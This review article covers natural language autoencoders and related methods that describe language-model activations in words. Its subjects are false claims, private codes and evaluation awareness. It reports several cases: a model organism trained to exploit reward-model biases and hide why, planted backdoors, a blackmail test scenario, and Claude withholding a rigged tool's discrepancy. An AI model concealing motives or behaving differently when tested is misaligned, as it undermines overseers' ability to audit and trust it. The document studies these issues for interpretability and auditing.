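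Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, like the questions Sonnet wrote for Bauer and colleagues. The method therefore does begin with labels, which teach the verbaliser what a description should look like and which subjects it should cover. The verbaliser can learn to produce these labels by text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text here instead of chatbot conversations, so that Claude would have less reason to speculate about an assistant's thoughts, but they did not study the effect carefully.

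### Two kinds of training at once

After the warm start, the labels disappear and each training step has three parts:

1. The verbaliser writes a group of different descriptions for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, and its weights move slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
3. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write the descriptions that gave the better reconstructions.

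For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and receives a score for each. The reconstruction error depends on the words it wrote, and a word cannot be adjusted by a small amount in the way a weight can. The score is the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, minus a penalty:

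$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{AV} \,\|\, \mathrm{AV}_{\text{init}}\big).$$

The penalty, scaled by $\beta$, keeps the descriptions fluent. It grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. The logarithm is left over from an earlier version, and informal experiments suggest that training without it is slower but produces better writing at the same FVE.

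Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training and using an NLA both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Training the activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 chip-hours, on a newer chip. The NLA writes about 500 tokens of description per activation, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would yield five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a longer conversation.

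Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, averaged neighbouring activations so that one description covers many tokens. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. As they averaged over wider windows, their NLA's descriptions for Qwen3-8B contained the secret words of Taboo models less often, because the word appears mainly in descriptions of the token that opens the assistant's turn. For another kind of secret, invented results that Qwen had presented as real, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the invented passage.

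### Hidden codes and copied text

A verbaliser could score well without describing anything, by developing a code with the reconstructor in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the descriptions and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French, all of which keep the meaning, lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but these changes also delete content.

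This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out codes based on meaning. For example, the verbaliser might name a particular king whenever a text is about Korean court politics. The name could help the reconstructor even if the text never mentions that king, and it would still be there after translation into French.

The verbaliser could also copy the input. It can't copy all of it, because the training texts are longer than the 500 tokens available for a description, but a partial copy may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Their best comparison is an NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions, which reached about 0.8. Much of the score is therefore achievable from the last 12 tokens alone. That NLA quoted 11.2 consecutive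 tokens of the text on average, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. Anthropic's descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences too, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that quotation does not dominate.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks with known answers, in which a language model had to predict something about the source network or its input from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the classification score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results can be used to compare NLAs with one another but not to show that a description contains anything beyond the input text.

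Bazzani and Mossing chose tasks that the source network could not do well from the text alone. Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text or a set of NLA descriptions of activations from that text. It did better with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

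An NLA can therefore beat a text-only baseline, unlike most of the verbalisers in earlier tests. Claude Opus 4.8 guessed much more accurately from the text, so the information was there, but Qwen evidently had trouble putting it into words. However, the verbaliser had practised writing out the features of texts in the style of a Claude model, unlike the Qwen that received the text. A copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of summary from the text might gain some of the same advantage.

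Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tasks rose steeply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions of Taboo models and of activations with an added concept mostly kept improving. But the descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems and those used to date books became less useful, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They think details that are more useful to the reconstructor may displace details that are useful to an auditor.

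### False claims, and signs that a claim is true

The descriptions contain many false claims about the input. For the rhyming couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use as an introductory example, some descriptions quote lines such as "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. (Lek and colleagues, in an outside audit, found no support in the text for more than three quarters of the claims from Anthropic's four released open-model NLAs.)

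To find out which claims are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from its descriptions that could be checked against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the description gave the correct subject but falsely claimed that the text cited a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

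Claims that the verbaliser repeated across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers took the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier ones contained each claim from the final one. This helps filter out details that the verbaliser invents afresh each time, but it helps less with words the verbaliser favours everywhere, because these recur too. One verbaliser, for example, kept mentioning a "book" for models with other secrets.

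The reconstructor might help identify false claims, because deleting a claim that has nothing to do with the activation should leave the reconstruction as good as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones. Among the false claims, it rose more for those related to the text. But the results varied a lot between claims, so the change in error for a single claim is a weak guide to whether it is true.

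All three checks concern claims about the input text, which a reader can verify by reading it. They do not establish how often the descriptions are right about what the source network is computing. A comparison with sparse autoencoders comes closer to this, and the autoencoders' features generally supported the descriptions. The agreement is hard to quantify because the NLA's claims tend to be more specific than the features.

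Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy during a final 50 steps of training. A language model judged accuracy by comparing each description with the text and several possible continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions mentioned artificially added concepts less often. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. The reward also doesn't cover claims about the source network's inner state, because the judge can't check them. It therefore doesn't directly train the verbaliser to be more accurate about what auditors most want to know.

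### Testing a reading of something nobody can observe

Some readings can be confirmed by other means. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and gave that answer instead of the tool's. Attribution graphs, which trace how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before Claude called the tool, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

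Evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a situation as a test, is harder to confirm. It matters because the model might behave differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but the NLA's descriptions also suggest this suspicion when the models don't mention it. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude did not blackmail the engineer or mention any suspicion, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

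There is no record of whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the descriptions can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether the descriptions changed in the same direction. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies and had a language model grade the description of each. They counted Claude as aware of being tested if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

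| What the researchers changed | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts instead of real use | More than 5% aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for internal coding sessions | The verbaliser recognises the format of a known test |
| Added a vector for or against "being tested" | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations | The verbaliser reads the added vector |
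| Rewrote prompts to sound realistic | Equal or lower awareness on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise | The artificial wording is gone from the text |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude. The 4% for coding sessions is two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

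Researchers computed the vectors for the second test as the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a similar prompt that does not. They added the vectors at every layer, at a strength that usually left the replies coherent. The effect also appeared on sets of exam questions where Claude never mentioned a test. For the third test, Claude rewrote the user prompts. For example, it turned a chemistry question with four options into a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it.

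*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but objects that this state need not be a belief about being tested. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt sounds would respond to the same changes in the same way. The objection is strong for SWE-bench, where some descriptions name the benchmark. An observer could name it by recovering the text and recognising its source, even if Claude did not suspect a test.

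The three experiments rule out the simpler explanations that the verbaliser mentions tests at random or only when Claude does. None of them, however, keeps the text fixed while changing only a belief that Claude formed by itself. The experiment with the added vector comes closest, but in it the researchers put the content into the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities. A short calculation shows why. If each description had the same independent chance of mentioning a test, a rate of 26% per transcript would correspond to

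$$1 - (1-0.26)^{1/50} \approx 0.006,$$

or six descriptions in a thousand. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same chance would give a rate of 70%. The figures can therefore only support comparisons made with the same procedure, and even these could mislead if suspicion is concentrated in a few places in one set of transcripts and spread out in another.

The measure can also miss suspicion, and on the blackmail test it found less awareness than Claude expressed openly. It sampled only fifty tokens from replies that run to thousands, so it often missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

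### An audit without the incriminating data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had trained to have a hidden motive, which gave them a known answer that a production model lacks. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the study claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to consult a doctor. Further training taught the organism to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason.

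The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, run as an agent that could talk to the organism and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the organism had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. In earlier work, auditors using sparse autoencoders had succeeded only when the autoencoders had been trained on the same texts as the organism, which suggests that the tools mainly helped auditors find those texts. This time, both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder were trained on generic text.

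Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the organism's training data. Auditors without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asks for a recipe, notices chocolate in it, and finds descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. Sometimes the descriptions include the name of the Oxford study.

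The grading rules may have helped the NLA somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier version undervalued. They checked the new version against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it and the use of a different auditor make the results hard to compare with those of the earlier audits. The NLA also raised the success rate when auditors could search all of the organism's training data. It provided no benefit when auditors could search only the texts from the first stage of training, because they often found the texts about the invented study almost immediately. The NLA also did not help auditors find many more of the odd habits.

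The layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Another NLA, trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network, described individual habits but not the idea that connects them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

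The verbaliser started as a copy of the organism. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues point out that its weights therefore already contained the Oxford study, even though the generic training text did not mention it. When a description names the study, the activation may have carried the idea, or it may have carried only "chocolate in a recipe" and the verbaliser added the rest. Li and colleagues found that observers added information from their own knowledge when they had learned facts about people that the source network had not.

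This matters less for an audit than it would elsewhere. The knowledge came from the organism in either case, and the auditor's task was to uncover it. But the result does not show that the organism was representing the study when it added the chocolate. Researchers could test this by running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a recipe with chocolate. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would have to come from the verbaliser. The Taboo results of Torrielli and colleagues are less ambiguous, because their verbalisers came from the base models and had never learned the secrets.

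### Prompted and unprompted readings

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and before the prompt contained any obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched.

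The researchers argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. An activation oracle asked whether the network represented the user as Russian could have answered "yes" just because that was plausible. The verbaliser received no such hint. The researchers would also have had to think of the question first, which seems unlikely.

The argument can be put as a ratio. A report of "Russian" is evidence to the extent that

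$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the activation carries it})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the activation does not})}$$

is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle says "yes" to the question 90% of the time when the activation carries the information and 45% of the time when it does not. The ratio is 2. A verbaliser that mentions Russian in only 20% of descriptions when it should, but in 0.5% when it shouldn't, has a ratio of 40. It misses the information far more often, yet a report from it is worth much more.

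Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that false reports are rare in this case. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions persistently mentioned the right language and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Such a count is needed because the absence of a leading question does little to guarantee accurate descriptions. The verbaliser that overused "book" had not been asked one either.

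They also tested how much the wording of a question matters. They turned verbalisers from different stages of NLA training into question-answering observers by fine-tuning them on the LatentQA questions. Simple rewordings changed the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. In one case, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results on the same task. The observers also gave invented reasons in confident terms. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one answered that the name "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be memorable. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made matters worse. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar fault in the public activation oracles, which "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific".

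NLA training gave these observers a better start than no preparation, but it was not clearly better than training them to reproduce the preceding tokens, which is simpler and takes less compute.

A researcher could also skip the observer and ask the source network whether a conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA. When the network answers a follow-up question, it can reread the whole conversation and connect clues that it had not connected while replying. The network might also answer dishonestly, whereas the verbaliser's training rewards it for conveying as much of the activation as possible.

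The second reason is plausible but untested, since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the same network and its reward does not check individual statements. The first depends on how much the verbaliser can work out for itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that it could infer more than the activation holds, but speculate that it has less opportunity to do so because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. That does limit it, but one activation can still reveal much of the text. When Li and colleagues reconstructed passages from a single activation, they often recovered the general sense. A capable language model may need only the general sense of a contrived story about an engineer's affair to suspect a test.

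## Whether a good reconstruction shows that a description is true

An NLA can reconstruct activations well even when many of the claims in its descriptions are false. Bazzani and Mossing give a typical description, for an input text that announces a Korean language programme's event where the winner receives Cornell gift cards. The description gets the subject right but mentions UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, neither of which appears in the excerpt they print.

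### Why a false claim can cost nothing

Training compares the activation $h$ only with the vector $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ that the reconstructor builds from the description $z$. Let $z'$ be the same description with "UC Berkeley" corrected to "Cornell". If the reconstructor builds the same vector from both, then

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z')\rVert^2,$$

and training has no reason to prefer the true version. This happens whenever the reconstructor ignores the name of the university.

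A false claim can also improve the score. For a given verbaliser, the reconstructor with the smallest expected squared error outputs the average activation over all the inputs that lead to the description $z$:

$$\mathrm{AR}^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z].$$

"UC Berkeley" can therefore help the reconstruction if the verbaliser tends to write it for texts about campus language clubs, just as the invented king can in descriptions of Korean court politics.

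Denamganaï proves a general version of this. Take any NLA and a reversible rule $\sigma$ for rewriting descriptions, such as swapping "France" and "Peru" throughout. Let a second verbaliser apply the rule to everything it writes, and let a second reconstructor undo it before rebuilding. Then

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}.$$

The two NLAs reconstruct exactly the same vectors, so they have the same FVE, but one writes "Peru" wherever the other writes "France". Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a description is true in the ordinary sense of its words.

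The proof shows that false descriptions can give good reconstructions, but not that this is likely. The warm start teaches the verbaliser ordinary English, and the penalty for drifting from it would discourage the swapped descriptions. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and truth may still be correlated in trained NLAs, so answering the question requires experiments.

### Starting an NLA from false descriptions

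In 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only these summaries.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 of the 780 steps. In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each summary, which made it harder to separate from the useful content. Even so, only 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and 0.6% after 200.

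Reinforcement learning therefore removes content that does not help the reconstructor. A description could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up some of them without adding information. But the sentence about Carthage disappeared because it was useless, not because it was false, and a false claim that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor.

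The third experiment tested such claims. The researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude did not follow the instruction perfectly, and almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody can check it against the source network's computation.

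| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the normal NLA, plausibility fell by almost two thirds while the FVE rose. A higher FVE is therefore poor evidence of truer descriptions, whether researchers compare two NLAs or two stages of the same one.

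The researchers offer two explanations, one of which is that a few true elements of a description account for most of its score. The last passage of a description usually concerns the last token of the text. Earlier work had found that removing this passage ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two passages hardly affects it. An NLA that started from last passages alone reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. Claude's false summaries mostly kept the last word, so the NLA that started from them had this information too.

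The other explanation is that Claude makes different false claims for different kinds of text. The reconstructor could then learn which kind of text each false claim indicates, as in the Berkeley example. The researchers did not test this separately, and both explanations may be partly right.

The experiments covered one fairly old model with seven billion parameters and used 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's configuration uses 100,000. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims about the theme were plausible 64% of the time, those about named entities 28% and those about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, so the fall in plausibility may be specific to smaller NLAs.

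### Right conversation, wrong details

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the general problem as a difference between sufficiency and faithfulness. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Denamganaï measured sufficiency and faithfulness separately on released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts of things such as what the user was asking for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for instance by replacing a trademark with a copyright. A second language model read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick out the true account.

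Some true accounts stand out by their wording alone. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the description of a different conversation, and reports how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covers. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, which gives

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 0.12.$$

For Gemma, the share was about 0.26. The same language model covered almost the whole distance when it read the conversation instead.

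It did much better when the false alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions, where chance is 0.5. The descriptions were therefore good enough to identify a conversation but gave little indication of which details were right. The verbaliser may not be the only cause. A linear probe on the same activations covered only 17% of the distance, so a single activation may not hold many of the details in a form that is easy to extract.

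### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests individual claims. The method first rescales the reconstruction score. If $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and "floor" is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations, the score of a description is

$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

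which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A language model then changes a single claim $c$ to a false alternative, or to a different one if it was already false, and leaves everything else alone. The grounding of the claim is the resulting drop in the score,

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}),$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the changed description. The claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05.

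Dingeto gives an example from a small transformer trained on artificial stories. Each story follows a template with five random choices: a name, a place, an object, an activity and something the character finds at the end. The source network's activation comes from a point between the third and fourth choices. In the example, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror, and later painted and found a shell. The reconstruction score was 0.94.

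Replacing "mirror" with another object lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.83. The drop of 0.11 is above the threshold, so the claim counts as grounded, even though Mia has no mirror.

| Claim | True of the story | Drop in score | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| shell | No | 0.00 | No |

Three of the four false claims are grounded, and the only true one is not. Grounding shows that the reconstructor depends on a word, but not that the word is correct. "Paint" is the clearest case. The template picks the activity at random and mentions it only after the point where the activation is taken, so the activation cannot contain it. The reconstructor must be getting some other information from the word.

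Dingeto then applied the test to 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The language model that Dingeto used for the edits made valid ones 99.3% of the time. Another model often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold.

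The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds only weakly to small changes. In a control with topics that the activations were known to encode, a related test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. A description may also convey the same fact in several places, so changing it in one place has little effect. Some of the other 98% of claims may therefore also have a basis in the activation.

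Tests that changed the whole description help explain the low figure. Paraphrasing it preserved 89% of the score, while masking all its content words preserved only 4%. The words together evidently affect the score, although hardly any single claim does. Dingeto concludes that the score mainly reflects the gist of the text. Probes on the same activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist, so many details may have been missing from the activations at that position or hard to extract.

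Training the verbaliser with a reward for grounded claims raised the reward, but a separate count of grounded claims stayed the same. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward measured.

### Private codes

Words such as "mirror" and "paint" in the story about Mia belong to a private code that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed while training together. In the artificial settings, Dingeto found such codes in all five runs with the standard training. In the affected parts of the description, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

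To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never received this verbaliser's descriptions. In the coded parts, 53 to 89% of the claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8 to 23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at its task.

This swap shows whether a claim helps only one reconstructor. A claim that passes can still be false, because two reconstructors that start as copies of the same network and are trained on the same kind of summaries may share a convention or stereotype that does not fit the particular text.

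It is less clear how common private codes are in full-sized NLAs. The artificial stories have vocabularies of only 6 to 20 words per choice, which makes it easy to give a word a new meaning. Denamganaï used reconstructors to pick out the true accounts of conversations, by comparing the vector built from each account with the vector built from the description. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points, but Qwen's did better when the true accounts were paraphrased, which Denamganaï could not explain. In an audit that Denamganaï also discusses, Anurin passed descriptions from one model's verbaliser to another model's reconstructor. Quality fell by the equivalent of about 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, so much of what an NLA learns seems to work outside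 the original pair of verbaliser and reconstructor.

### Training the source network to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the source network instead of the observer. In the method, called RECAP, small linear classifiers read the source network's activations while it trains, and predict content that researchers have chosen in advance. The source network learns to make their task easy as well as to predict text:

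$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the source network's weights, $\phi$ is the classifiers' weights, $y$ is the chosen content and $w$ is the importance of the second task. Researchers discard the classifiers afterwards and test the network with newly trained probes, because the network and the original classifiers might have developed a code that only they share.

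In the artificial stories, new probes then recovered the chosen content every time it came before the activation. New NLAs described it correctly in nearly every case, and no private codes appeared. The loss on predicting ordinary text rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Dingeto also trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, further so that its activations would show which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is within the margin of error. With 512 chosen words instead of 64, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

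RECAP helped the verbaliser less than it helped the probes. With RECAP, 44% of the words the verbaliser stated had occurred, up from 6% for the ordinary network, but most were still wrong. However, a probe could rank the verbaliser's true words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

The probe was also tested against an attacker who replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the best one lowered it by only 0.022, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the false word. The RECAP probe still separated false words from true ones with an AUROC of 0.952, while a probe on the ordinary network was at chance.

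RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the set that researchers had chosen beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning also erased most of the improvement within 250 steps, though applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved most of it. RECAP may suit a developer who wants to monitor a known list of facts in a new model, but it does not help an auditor interpret an existing model or find a motive that nobody suspected.

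### Text that the source network can check

A reconstructor is a trained model and can adapt to the verbaliser. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, use the frozen source network as the judge instead. Their observer, a maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM), receives an activation or any other direction $v$ in activation space. It writes a text $x$ that should make the source network's own activations point the same way. The score is

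$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the source network's activation at token $t$ of the new text. Anyone can check the result by running the source network on the text. A private code cannot develop between observer and judge, because the judge does not learn. The MAEM could still find strange texts that happen to score well, although the ones it produced were about as fluent as the original passages.

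The researchers trained a MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B on activations from English web text and on directions from a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with an NLA and with a search through 10 million tokens of web text for the passages that best fit a direction. The first row below gives cosine similarities after subtracting the average activation. The other rows give the share of cases where the output identified or named the right concept.

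| Test | MAEM | NLA | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an activation from a new text | 0.80 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.60 |
| Concept behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Behaviour behind a steering vector | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Concept that a short passage implies | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Unstated intermediate step in a factual prompt | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The first test favours the MAEM because an NLA does not learn to write texts that reproduce an activation. Doubling the corpus raised the search score by only about 0.025. At that rate, the search would need roughly 250 times as much text to match a single text from the MAEM.

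The NLA named unstated concepts more often, but its outputs were about four times as long and so had more chances to contain the right word. When the researchers had a language model judge the outputs and subtracted hits on concepts from other examples, the NLA's lead was no longer significant on short passages but remained clear on the factual prompts.

The strongest evidence that the MAEM reads the source network comes from planted backdoors. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the network small adapters, each of which added one direction to its activations after a trigger word. After "Norway", for example, the network would write "rage, hate, destroy". The MAEM received only the added direction, which no input text had produced, so it had no text to recover. 85% of its texts contained one of the planted words, though the researchers tried each direction with both signs and counted the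 better result, which raises the figure somewhat. For backdoors triggered by a three-digit code, the share was 21%, compared with at most 2% for words from a different backdoor.

The check with the source network shows that a text is enough to produce a similar activation, but not which part of the text matters or what else would produce the same activation. Given eight attempts, the MAEM activated 89% of the features of a sparse autoencoder that it had not trained on. But when a language model described the features from the MAEM's texts, its descriptions covered only 38% of the other passages that activate the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The MAEM's texts tend to resemble one another, so they illustrate only part of what a feature responds to.

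A good match also does not rule out text inversion. One passage mentions a cart with a faulty wheel and "aisle six" but never names a shop. The MAEM responded with a similar scene in a grocery store. Its text may have reproduced the activation because of the cart and the aisle, and the MAEM may have added "grocery store" because those details in its own text implied it. Researchers could test this by removing "grocery store" from the text and running the source network on it again, which would be Dingeto's claim test without a trained reconstructor.

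### Rewards for keeping to the text

In their two-step method, Zhao and colleagues try to reduce false claims by rewarding the inversion model for preserving the input text. The reward for a reconstruction is

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A,$$

where $G$ measures whether it supports the right answer to a question about the gist, $D$ does the same for a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap of names and numbers with the original. In preference training, the model receives a better and a worse reconstruction of the same text and learns to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. The contrast is essential. Training on the better reconstructions alone hardly improved the answers.

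They also tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. They compared it with three observers that answer questions directly from the activation.

| Result | Direct observers | Two steps, before preference training | Two steps, after preference training | Guessing without any text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
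| Correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Age within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Correct clinical finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% | 0% |

The two-step method produced far fewer invented names, probably because it separates reconstruction from answering. If the reconstruction contains no name, the model that answers from it can output that no name is given, while an observer that answers directly tends to produce one. Preference training was not the reason, since the rate of invented names was already 6% before it.

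Preference training improved the recovery of general content. On a set of harmful requests, the share of correctly identified intentions rose from 64% to 77%. A different language model from the one used in training judged these answers, so the gain is not just an adaptation to one judge. But preference training may lose details that its reward doesn't measure. The patient's sex, for example, could be recovered no better than by guessing, presumably because the training questions rarely asked about it.

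When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout NLA training, the descriptions became vaguer, which is another such drawback. The description of the Korean event no longer named the wrong universities, but instead mentioned an "Academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but would fit a great many other texts. When they limited the reward to the last 50 steps, the score on their vagueness scale rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

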